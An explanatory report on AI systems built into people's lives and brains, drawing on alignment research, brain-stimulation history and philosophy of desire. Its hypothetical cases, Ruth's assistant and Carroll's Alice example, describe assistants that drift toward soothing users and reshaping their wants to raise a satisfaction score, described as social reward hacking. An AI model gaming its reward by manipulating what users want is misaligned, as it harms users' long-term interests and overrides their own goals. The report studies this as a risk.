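# AI systems integrated with a person, and the risk that they steer the person's emotions and goals

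## The concern and the ideas needed to follow it

An AI layer is an AI system that works continuously between a person's feelings and plans and the outside world. It may run on a phone, listen through an earpiece or be implanted in the skull. It picks up signs of how the person is doing and responds by answering, reminding or recommending, or in some implants by stimulating the brain. The concern is that a layer that works to keep a person emotionally satisfied may succeed by changing what the person wants, since a want that has gone away no longer needs to be satisfied.

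Most work in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, has treated those values as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call this unrealistic and argue that it can lead developers to unintentionally reward systems for influencing their users. One prominent advocate of an AI layer that serves the emotions is Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants. He suggested in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024) that a benign AI might be "simply trying to make the human limbic system happy". The limbic system is a loose name for brain structures involved in emotion and motivation.

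### An everyday case

Ruth has moved to a new city for work and lives alone. Every evening, an assistant on her phone asks how she feels. The company uses her answers as the assistant's score and adjusts the software so that they improve. Ruth sings in a choir on Thursdays, has half translated a novel, and has quarrelled with an old friend.

On a bad evening the assistant can soothe Ruth. It can agree that the friend behaved badly, tell her that one missed rehearsal doesn't matter, and keep her company until she sleeps. Or it can support the friendship and her projects by helping her draft an awkward message and asking about the chapter she is avoiding. Soothing usually brings a better answer the same evening. Support often makes that evening worse, because the friend doesn't reply or Ruth comes home tired. Any benefit comes weeks later, when nobody could trace her good mood back to a reminder.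 If the company uses the evening answers to adjust the software, it will therefore lean toward soothing, even though nobody at the company decided that Ruth should see less of her friends.

A year later, Ruth has left the choir and doesn't miss it. The translation is in a drawer. She sincerely reports that she feels fine most evenings.

A case like this raises the questions of whether the layer changes what the person wants, and whose goals the person and the layer then pursue. Answering the first doesn't settle the second. An assistant could leave Ruth's wants unchanged and still work for the company, say by steering her toward concerts that pay the company a commission. If she had asked in January for help caring less about the quarrel, the assistant would have changed one of her wants while carrying out her own goal. In the case as it stands, the goals might belong to Ruth as she was,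 to Ruth as she is now, or to the company that chose the score. She and the assistant might also now be pursuing good answers in the evening, which nobody ever adopted as a goal.

Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about health raises satisfaction more than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating badly and truly content. She now endorses the assistant's influence, though her earlier self would be horrified by it, and it isn't obvious which self the assistant should serve.

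### Wants, signals and changes

Psychologists separate liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. Someone who reaches for the phone at every buzz but enjoys almost nothing on it has strong wanting and little liking. Robinson and Berridge (2024) review the experiments behind this distinction, including several of their own, in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the chemical messenger dopamine in two brain regions central to reward never ate or pursued anything of their own accord, but they still licked their lips when an experimenter put sugar solution in their mouths. When experimenters stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food more but showed no sign of enjoying it more.

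The drive can also escape a person's notice. In one study, cocaine users insisted that both buttons they were given delivered salt water, yet they pressed the one that delivered a very low dose of the drug more often. Robinson and Berridge put this cue-triggered "wanting" in quotation marks, and *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that they do so because the ordinary word refers to a goal a person can state, such as Ruth's wish to finish her translation. In this report, asking whether a layer changes what someone wants covers both the cue-triggered drive and the stated goal.

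A satisfaction signal is whatever a system measures as a sign that the person is content, such as Ruth's evening answer, a star rating, a customer's return the next day, or a reading from the brain. These signals measure different things. A rating after the event is probably closer to a measure of liking, and a return visit to a measure of wanting. A system whose developers train it on return visits could therefore raise its signal by strengthening an urge that brings little pleasure.

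In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) describe how such a signal goes wrong between a person and a sociable machine. Alignment researchers already use "reward hacking" to describe a system scoring well by means its makers did not intend, such as an imagined cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean. Kirk and colleagues propose the term "social reward hacking" for cases where the system flatters or draws close to the user in ways that shape the user's preferences and perceptions, raising a short-term score such as conversation length but harming the user's long-term well-being. They think it may be most worrying where neither the system nor the user intends it, as in Ruth's situation.

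Preference influence is a change in what a person wants that is caused by the system serving that person. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives the example of a casual listener whom YouTube's recommendations turn into an obsessed fan over one weekend. The main difficulty is establishing the cause. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against how the person's preferences would have developed had the system done nothing. Comparing Ruth in January with Ruth in December is therefore not enough to show that the assistant influenced her, because she might have left the choir anyway. Under the same definition, it would also count as influence if the assistant kept her attached to a choir she would otherwise have outgrown.

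Some changes in what a person wants matter more than others. Kanwal and Tran sort preferences into momentary wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. Value drift is a gradual change in the deeper preferences on that list, a change the person did not choose and might have rejected beforehand. For example, a lawyer takes a corporate job for two years to pay off debts, planning to return to legal aid, but by forty has gradually stopped seeing the point of legal aid.

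Two recent experiments show how far a conversation with a chatbot can move people in this area, and neither effect amounts to drift. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with an AI "thinking partner" for at most ten minutes moved participants' stated priorities toward values centred on themselves by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points more than in a group that had no such conversation. The AI did not name any values or argue for any direction. The shift faded quickly, which fits the usual view in psychology that a situation can temporarily activate some values over others without changing their underlying order.

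*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found a longer-lasting effect. In the study, 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their ratings. When the chatbot pushed for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it pushed for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that people had not discussed in moral terms hardly changed.

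The design calls for some caution because the chatbot nearly always pushed toward the middle of the scale, and extreme first ratings tend to move that way when people are asked again, even if nobody argues with them. The comparison ratings averaged close to the middle, where shifts up and down would largely cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses exclude this explanation. Even if they are right, the result concerns judgments of particular acts after one conversation, whereas drift would mean a change in someone's basic aims over months.

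An endorsed change is a change in what a person wants that they approve of on reflection, knowing how it came about. For example, a man asks a friend to drag him out running every morning until he enjoys it, and a year later he does enjoy it and knows why. Kanwal and Tran propose a related test, under which a system may act only in ways that the person, looking back, would not much wish to revise. This test leaves a gap because it relies on the preferences the person ends up with, which the layer may have produced. Requiring knowledge closes part of the gap. Ruth approves of her evenings, but she doesn't know that the company tuned the assistant on her answers, and she might be angry to find out. She might also not mind, in which case her approval would be better informed, but it would still be unclear how much it should count.

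### Degrees of integration

Integration is how closely the AI layer connects with the person. The degrees below differ in what the system can observe and what it can alter.

| Degree | What the system can observe | What it can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | What the person types or says in a session, and any ratings | The information, arguments and tone the person meets in that session |
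| Always-on companion | The same over months, with habits, voice and, given permission, calendar and messages | Daily routine, what comes to the person's attention, and the person's sense of having a relationship |
| Wearable | Pulse, sleep and movement, including signs of stress the person has not noticed | The timing of prompts, which it can match to the state of the body |
| Implant that reads | Electrical activity of the nerve cells near its electrodes | Nothing in the brain directly; only what a connected computer does in response |
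| Implant that stimulates | Nothing by itself; brain activity if it also records | The activity of nerve cells, and through it sensation, movement or, at some sites, mood and drive |

A chat assistant can become a companion with little new hardware. Kirk and colleagues take three marks of a close relationship from social psychology: each side's behaviour affects the other, neither side is replaceable, and past interactions shape present ones. They argue that memory and personalisation give people a sense of all three. This matters for influence because people take advice more readily from those they feel close to.

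Both kinds of implant are brain-computer interfaces, devices that record brain activity, stimulate it, or both, and exchange signals with a computer. Musk said in 2024 that Neuralink's second patient had about 400 electrodes providing signals, and that the company's next product, Blindsight, would let blind people see by triggering neurons in the visual cortex. These implants have medical aims related to movement and sight. A reading implant of this sort may reveal less about Ruth's loneliness than a chat assistant she confides in, so a deeper connection to the body does not by itself give a system more influence over what a person wants.

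Closed-loop stimulation is different because the device adjusts its stimulation according to the brain activity it measures. If that activity tracks mood, the same device both reads the satisfaction signal and can change it. Ruth can ignore the evening question or answer it falsely, but it is harder for a person to withhold or fake brain activity that a device measures directly.

### When influence becomes suspect

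Influencing a person's emotions and goals is not objectionable in itself. A good teacher leaves pupils wanting to read things they had never heard of. Friends talk each other out of bad marriages, therapy aims to weaken certain desires, and a drug for depression may restore the desire for company. Kanwal and Tran hold that preference influence is neither bad nor avoidable, and they cite public health campaigns against smoking as deliberate preference-shaping that people widely accept. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main reason to use a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot.

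Trying to prevent all change in a person's values would also do harm. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an assistant which anchors users to their present values may keep them from the experiences through which people grow. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* asks designers to build systems that neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

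We then need to say what makes a change suspect. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) separates permissible preference change from outright manipulation. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) presumes that influence is acceptable unless it has some property that makes it wrong, and groups possible properties from moral philosophy into five categories: secrecy, harm, loss of agency, breach of privacy, and service to interests the person does not hold. For an AI layer, four features deserve the most attention: whether the change is hidden, whether it is hard to reverse, whether it serves someone else, and whether the earlier self would have refused it.

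Either the aim of an influence or its method can be hidden. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues give the example of a social media user who knows that the feed exists to hold attention but not that it does so by recommending ever more conspiratorial videos. Secrecy is neither necessary nor sufficient for wrongdoing. A rehabilitation robot that obscures a stroke patient's true progress may speed recovery. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics such as charm and guilt that can work openly, and *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that people can be manipulated in ways they see and understand. The evidence that people miss a chatbot's influence is also weaker than it may sound. Teng and colleagues infer it from participants finding the persuasive and neutral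 chatbots equally likeable and convincing, rather than from asking them whether they noticed any influence.

Reversibility is not one of the five headings in *SHAPE*, though it arguably matters more for a layer that stays with someone for years. A change can be hard to undo because the person's circumstances have changed. By the time Ruth reconsiders, the choir has filled her place and the friend has stopped calling. The person may also no longer want to undo it. Carroll and colleagues describe a "lock-in" in which developers ask users again what they want, and the users, already changed, ask for more of the same. Some physical changes also persist. Robinson and Berridge report that the heightened response to drugs behind some addictions lasts for months or years after the last dose, although this doesn't show that a chat assistant does anything comparable. Learning to read is also hard to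 reverse, and no one objects to it, so irreversibility matters mainly because it makes mistakes more harmful.

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues set a demanding standard for whose interests influence should serve. Influence can be wrong because it advances someone else's interests over the person's own, even if the person isn't harmed and the influencer gains nothing. Ordinary commerce can meet this standard. An employer who pays a salary influences people for the employer's own ends, but they get something they want in return. The company behind Ruth's assistant is harder to judge. It wants her to renew her subscription and she wants to feel better, and for most of the year these aims coincide. They diverge over the choir, because an evening out is good for Ruth but doesn't raise the score.

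The earlier self's refusal is the feature closest to value drift and the hardest to turn into a rule, because most adults want things they would have refused at sixteen. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If its developers use his starting preferences as the standard, the chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if he would inevitably have questioned them later. Kanwal and Tran would limit how far and how fast a system may move someone from the path they would otherwise have taken, but they concede that this baseline fails when that path involves addiction or violence. Somebody then has to decide which changes count as improvements. Ruth never had the chance to refuse, because the company asked her each evening how she felt but never asked whether she minded caring less about the choir.

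## 1954 to 2018: brain stimulation that changed moods and desires

Some patients wanted one thing while a current ran through an electrode in their brain, and another when it stopped. Their doctors had to decide which wishes to follow long before anyone could build an assistant like Ruth's. The research behind these treatments began in the early 1950s at McGill University in Montreal.

### Rats that worked for a current

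The psychologist James Olds and the graduate student Peter Milner planned to explore an area of the midbrain that controls sleep, not to look for reward, according to Olds's account, reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*. A biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) describes how Olds put a rat in an open space and pressed a hand-held button to send a quarter-second burst of current into its brain. The rat kept going back to where it had felt the last burst.

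In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. The lever delivered current for three hours, then did nothing for another half hour. The experimenters divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat pressed at least once (NeuWrite West, *Olds & Milner, 1954*). Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed in 75 to 92 per cent of the intervals while the lever worked and in 6 to 21 per cent after it stopped working (SimpleStudy, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*).

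Rates were much higher at other sites. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reported that a rat getting no current stepped on the pedal about 25 times in its first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening in the box, and five times an hour or less after that. With a rewarding current, the rate was at least 200 an hour from the start, and in one part of the midbrain it reached 7,000, or nearly two presses a second. The effect depended heavily on the electrode's position. In an early experiment with 76 electrodes, rats worked for the current at 36 points, avoided it at 11 and showed no preference at the rest.

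To test whether the pressing was just a compulsion produced by the small box, Olds made hungry rats run a maze, some for food and some for current. By the end, the rats running for current were as fast as those running for food. Their first run of the day also sped up, from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth, although they had felt no current since the day before. They had evidently learned where the current was and went to get it. In another test, rats had to cross a floor that shocked their feet, and they put up with more pain for brain stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would for a meal. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. *Dopamine and Beyond* adds that rats will pursue such stimulation in preference to food and water.

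"Pleasure centre" was a natural name for these sites, partly because it challenged a common theory of the time. Many psychologists believed that animals act only to reduce drives such as hunger and pain, so that a reward is only relief. Rats that worked to give their own brains extra stimulation did not fit this theory. Olds took the result as support for the older view that animals act to gain pleasure as well as to avoid pain, and in 1956 he titled a *Scientific American* article "Pleasure Centers in the Brain". His former student Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits the 1954 paper with having "brought pleasure into the brain".

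The paper itself had claimed less. It called the stimulation rewarding "in the sense that the experimental animal will stimulate itself", which describes the rats' behaviour, and nobody had measured whether they enjoyed it.

### Separating wanting from liking

By the 1980s researchers knew that nerve fibres releasing dopamine were central to reward, and the dominant theory was that dopamine produced the pleasure. Robinson and Berridge recall believing this too. They changed their minds after Berridge looked for dopamine's effect on the pleasure of taste and couldn't find it.

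Researchers had to measure an animal's pleasure separately from how hard it would work for a reward. How much a rat eats is a poor measure of pleasure, because a rat that has lost the drive to approach food will leave food it might enjoy. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that experimenters can avoid this problem by putting a taste straight into the animal's mouth and recording its facial reactions. Rats lick their lips at sweetness and gape at bitterness, much as human infants do.

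If dopamine produced pleasure, drugs that block it should have reduced the lip-licking, but they did not. The rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine licked their lips too. Aversion training taught these same rats to dislike the sweet taste, and they then gaped at it. A drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine made them lick their lips more. Their reactions changed with the value of the taste, which a fixed reflex would not do, though we can still only infer what a rat feels.

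Studies of people, who can describe what they feel, support the same conclusion. When experimenters suppress dopamine in volunteers, the volunteers report wanting rewards less but liking them as much as before. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells, yet patients give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, including patients too apathetic to seek them out.

Robinson and Berridge describe the reverse case, in an experiment where rats encountered a metal rod that gave mildly painful shocks. Ordinary rats touched it once or twice and then kept away. In other rats, the experimenters used light to activate cells in the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, whenever the rat encountered the rod. These rats hovered over the rod, touched it repeatedly, and climbed a barrier to reach it, although nothing suggested that the shocks had stopped hurting. The stimulation made rats want whatever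 was present at the time. When experimenters paired it with sugar, rats pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, and when they paired it with cocaine, rats did the opposite.

Edmund Rolls argues that the split between wanting and pleasure is only apparent. His theory, set out in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, is that evolution had to specify each reward just once, as a goal, and that the same specification makes an animal work for the reward and produces the emotion when it arrives. On his account, the "wanting" in these experiments is a conditioned approach to cues. The disagreement is partly about scope, since Robinson and Berridge also limit their claim to the cue-triggered drive. A person's reasoned plans may still follow what the person expects to enjoy. But Rolls accepts that conditioned wanting contributes to addiction, and that is enough for a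 strong urge to persist where pleasure does not explain it.

Olds's count of lever presses therefore measured how much the rats wanted the current, but not how much they liked it. Counting how often users return to an AI companion has much the same limitation.

In the early 1960s, two patients of the psychiatrist Robert Heath became the first people to stimulate their own brains by pressing buttons that controlled implanted electrodes. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* reports that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One of the two kept pressing a button even though the stimulation irritated him, because each time he felt he was about to recover a memory.

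Heath later tried to use the effect to change what someone wanted. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) recounts how in 1972 he stimulated the brain of a 24-year-old gay man with severe depression and epilepsy, to see whether pleasurable stimulation would lead him to have sex with a woman. The man did, and Heath counted the experiment a success. It is now notorious in the history of conversion therapy. The man had consented, but the goal was Heath's, and the surgeons had implanted the electrodes for another purpose.

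### Patients whose wishes changed with the current

Modern deep brain stimulation uses thin electrodes in the brain and a battery-powered stimulator under the skin, usually below the collarbone. In the cases below, the doctor or the patient set the strength of the current. Some later implants adjust it automatically.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She controlled the strength of the stimulation with a dial and soon found that it also produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks quotes passages from the paper about what followed. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. She continued despite several episodes of disturbed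 heart rhythm. At times she begged for limits on her access to the device, but each time she soon demanded it back.

As long as she held the dial, she could act on whatever she wanted at that moment. Her doctors had a medical reason for giving her that control, since she was the best judge of her own pain, but the arrangement included no way to handle a conflict between her wishes. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that the case established the potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation. Calling it addiction gives priority to her request for limits and treats her wish to have the dial back as a symptom. The damage to her health and family is a good reason for that choice, which is also easier to make because she had asked for the limits herself.

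*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after surgeons placed electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps to control movement, the stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to make his own decisions. A mood stabiliser did not help. When the doctors changed the settings, his judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. They found no setting that avoided both the mania and the severe symptoms, so he had to choose between them.

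The patient could either live in a nursing home without stimulation, clear-headed but dependent on others for everything, or live on a psychiatric ward with stimulation, mobile but manic. The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because only then was he mentally competent. He chose to receive stimulation and live on the ward, and the doctors did as he asked.

His doctors let him decide while he was clear-headed how he would be treated when manic, on the usual legal ground that a valid choice requires insight into what one is choosing. They could defend this procedure, but it is less certain that it revealed what he wanted apart from either condition. When he was clear-headed he could not leave his bed, which gave him a strong reason to choose anything that let him walk, and in that sense his illness influenced his answer too.

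Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, distinguish two effects of stimulation that are mixed together in a case like this. Stimulation may affect whether patients can make a decision at all, and it may affect which option they pick. Meier and D'Sa argue that doctors should use their ability to turn the current off and on again to obtain preferences that are more authentically the patient's. If a patient gives the same answer in both states, doctors have more reason to trust it. If the answers differ, doctors still need a reason to prefer one, and competence provides that reason only if the patient is competent in just one of the two states.

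Authenticity may deserve respect as well as competence. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer discussed a case in which stimulation reduced a patient's competence but made the patient feel less alienated, and she saw a conflict between autonomy and authenticity. According to a reply reproduced in Myth of Medicine's *Deep-brain stimulation (DBS) treatment compromises a person's decision-making competence* (2013), autonomy requires both competence and authenticity. On that view, doctors who consult the patient only in the competent state may still fail to respect the patient's autonomy.

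Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 33-year-old German man whose competence was not in doubt. He had severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, and had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system. After a battery change, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked the man to rate his well-being and anxiety out of ten. At 1 volt his well-being was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 4 volts his well-being was 10 and his anxiety was gone. At 5 volts he felt ecstatic and almost out of control, and his anxiety rose back to 7. They agreed on 3 volts, which left him near normal on both.

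The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting. He said he felt fine but wanted to be "a little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, telling him that a person needs room for ordinary ups and downs. In a 2012 paper, Synofzik and two colleagues wrote that doctors have no duty to go beyond established therapeutic levels because a patient wants it. They had no objection in principle to raising someone's happiness this way, but cited the lack of evidence that it does people good, the risk of serious harm, and the cost.

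The man made the request at the setting that both of them had accepted as normal, so it is hard to dismiss as a product of euphoria. But he had felt 4 volts the day before, and the memory may have strengthened his wish. Synofzik relied on a medical standard for where treatment ends, rather than choosing between the man's earlier and later selves. *Nautilus* points out that this reasoning is weak because everyone is an expert on their own mood, while few patients know how to regulate a heartbeat. The man gave in, but after a while he stopped coming to his check-ups and disappeared from view.

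Sometimes nobody minds the change. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes "Mr. B.", who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. Surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens when he was 59 or 60. Within six months, with the help of behavioural therapy, his score on a standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt confident and calm and called himself "Mr. B. II".

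At about the same time he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. Music had never meant much to him, though he had preferred the Rolling Stones for decades. From then on he listened almost only to Cash, bought all the CDs and DVDs, and for years never tired of them. When the stimulators ran down or went off by accident, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites again.

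That return is the best evidence that the stimulation caused the new taste, but it is one man's behaviour outside any controlled test. Losing stimulation may also have changed his mood and confidence, which affect what people like to hear. Mantione and colleagues consider this explanation, since he said he felt like the hero of a film in Cash's songs. They think the listening was not a new compulsion, because it gave him pleasure, no anxiety came before it, and he felt no distress when something prevented it. Mr. B. plainly liked the music as well as wanting it, which limits the comparison with the rats that pursued whatever was at hand during stimulation.

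The doctors had no reason to intervene, so by default they deferred to Mr. B's preferences under stimulation. Before treatment, he had agreed to have his obsessions treated and had said nothing about music. Few people would object, because his new taste in music harmed no one and went away when the current stopped. If the stimulation had made him indifferent to his wife, his consent form would have seemed much less adequate.

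### The same effect from a pill

Few people have brain electrodes, and four patients are too few to show how often such changes happen. There is better data on dopamine agonists, drugs that make up for some of the dopamine lost in Parkinson's disease by acting directly on the brain's dopamine receptors. In *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (2010), Daniel Weintraub and colleagues surveyed 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada for compulsive gambling, compulsive buying, compulsive sexual behaviour and binge eating. Among patients taking an agonist, 17.1 per cent had at least one of these, compared with 6.9 per cent of the others. Across the whole group, 5.0 per cent had a gambling problem and 5.7 per cent bought compulsively.

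A one-time survey cannot prove that the drugs caused the difference, because doctors may prescribe agonists more often to some kinds of patients, particularly younger ones. Other evidence makes a causal role likely. Robinson and Berridge note that unmedicated Parkinson's patients are less prone than other people to drug abuse and behavioural addictions, so the disease itself does not explain the urges. They write that up to 45 per cent of patients on agonists may develop strong new urges. That figure is not comparable with Weintraub's, because one-time surveys miss urges that start later or have already passed.

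Some patients also crave the medicine itself, L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. They take far more than prescribed, and some visit several neurologists to collect prescriptions. They do not report liking the medicine more than other patients do. In brain scans of these patients, the dopamine released by L-dopa rose with how much they said they wanted it, but not with how much they said they liked it.

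In these cases, doctors generally give priority to what the patient wanted before taking the drug, and they lower the dose or change the drug. They can usually point to evidence from the patient's life, such as decades without gambling and the debts since. The drawback is that the drug also lets the patient move. Many patients feel the new urge as their own, so they may not mention it to a doctor who doesn't ask.

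### Whether stimulation changes who people are

Ethicists have written a large literature on cases like these, and some researchers think it is larger than the evidence justifies. In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018), Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen reviewed more than 1,500 articles on whether deep brain stimulation alters personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy or the self. They found that theoretical papers mentioning such changes had multiplied, while first-hand studies of patients remained scarce and many reports concerned a single case. They suspected a speculative bubble, in which ethicists cite one another more than they cite data. They still regarded changes after surgery as a serious ethical concern and asked for better instruments to measure them.

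Their criticism applies to the electrode cases above. Each describes one person, and doctors publish the cases that surprise them, so a reader who knew only these cases would greatly overestimate how often stimulation transforms someone.

Others had already warned against the opposite mistake of denying such effects. *The Clinical and Ethical Practice of Neuromodulation* (Christen and Müller, 2017) included an essay by Donatus Cyron on the mental side effects of stimulation for movement disorders, subtitled "The Futility of Denial". Jonathan Pugh and colleagues replied to Gilbert in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*. They accepted that ethical claims should match the evidence but doubted that the trials Gilbert wanted could show whether stimulation changes personality directly. A patient may change because of the current, because a long illness has lifted,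 or because a marriage has to adjust to both. Pugh and colleagues argued that whether the change matters morally is more important than how it came about.

A case report can also be stronger evidence than the name suggests. When a preference disappears after the current is switched off and returns when it is switched on again, the patient serves as his own comparison, although a blinded test would be better. Much of the dispute is also about "personality", a broad and vague term. The evidence for the narrower claim that intervening in the reward system can give people new wants includes controlled animal experiments and thousands of patients on medication, as well as the electrode cases. Gilbert's review does little to weaken that claim.

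Patients often describe the change as a return to themselves. Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder for *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), and some said that stimulation had made them more themselves. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who stimulates a different region to treat severe depression, gives a similar account in *Nautilus*. Her first patient felt a sudden calm that vanished when the current stopped, and compared it to finding the first shoots of spring. Mayberg says she removes something that was holding her patients back and adds no happiness. She distrusts stimulation of the reward system because she expects it to make people demand more and more current. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who stimulates that system, replies that the core of depression is the inability to feel pleasure, and that he has never seen mania in the patients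 he treats at his preferred site.

Stimulation can also make choices more careful. Heldmann, Berding and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Brain Stimulation of Nucleus Accumbens Region in Alcoholism Affects Reward Processing*, tested a 38-year-old man being treated for severe alcohol addiction. In a gambling task, he took fewer risks with the current on than off. He had presumably sought treatment to overcome his addiction, so it would be odd to insist that his real self was the one without the current.

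For *Neurosurgery in Parkinson Disease* (2006), Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 patients before and after surgery. Many said afterwards that they no longer felt like themselves, even though they could move much better. Neither these accounts nor the happier ones can settle whether a desire is really the patient's own, because patients judge their state of mind while they are in it.

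Restoring someone's real wants also requires an earlier self to return to. The idea fits a gambler who placed his first bet at 60, after starting a new drug. It fits Mr. B. less well, because he had been ill since he was about 13 and had no adult life without the disorder to go back to. He approved of the change, but he did so as Mr. B. II, after it had already happened.

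## 1971 to 2015: arguments about changing one's own desires

Philosophers had long argued about how much approval like Mr. B.'s, which came only after the change, should count. Harry Frankfurt started much of the modern discussion in 1971 with "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". He was trying to explain what distinguishes persons from other creatures, and his answer gave later writers terms for the wants people accept as their own and the wants they don't.

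### Wants about wants

Frankfurt called a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette, a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. In an example repeated in course notes from Pomona College, a doctor would like to feel his addicted patients' craving so that he can understand them, but he doesn't want to take the drug. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to move one to act. Frankfurt thought that having such volitions is what makes someone a person. He called creatures without them "wantons", a group in which he included all non-human animals, young children and some adults. A wanton may be good at getting what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

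Frankfurt compared three drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants to resist his craving, and when he fails, he can truthfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The wanton addict has no view on whether his craving should move him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. Frankfurt held that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on, but that his will is not free, because he would crave the drug whatever he thought about craving it. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon explains that the willing addict's desire is only by coincidence one he wants to act on.

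Ruth in December resembles the willing addict. She would rather stay in with the assistant than sing, and she is content with that preference. But the assistant may have produced both the preference and the contentment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), this is a general weakness of accounts like Frankfurt's, because someone could brainwash a person into endorsing a motive, even in a way that left the endorsement responsive to reasons.

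Adding further levels doesn't help, because if a second-order volition is trustworthy only when the person also approves of it, that approval needs the support of a third-order volition, and so on. Frankfurt tried to stop the regress by appealing to "decisive commitments" and later to a person's "satisfaction" with their motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* gives his explanation of satisfaction as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". That may describe a settled mind, but it is a poor test when an AI layer works to keep someone emotionally satisfied, since the layer would remove restlessness whether or not the underlying want was the person's own.

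Other philosophers, including John Christman and Alfred Mele, look at how a person came to hold an attitude. On these accounts, someone whose education removed the ability to question their own beliefs is governed by whoever designed that education. Everyone's upbringing shaped them without their consent, so the difficulty is to distinguish influences that spoil a person's reasoning from those that merely form it, without assuming the idea of self-government being explained. Still, this approach directs attention to available evidence. One could compare the company's records of what the assistant said on Thursdays with Ruth's reasons for leaving the choir, whereas asking her again how she feels about leaving would only produce the same answer.

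A second-order desire isn't always the better guide, either. The lecturer at Pomona College asks students to find a case where a person would be freer acting on the desire they wish they didn't have. A woman who grew up believing that ambition is unbecoming might wish she didn't want to study medicine. An assistant that followed her second-order desire would help her stop wanting to study medicine.

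### The experience machine and the people already inside it

Frankfurt's account leaves open whether it is bad for someone to be content with wants that a machine gave them. The standard test case comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like, such as writing a great poem or being loved, and that makes them forget they are connected to it. Users in this version come out every two years to choose their next experiences, while those in his 1989 version enter for life. Nozick expected most people to refuse to connect, and thought this showed that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

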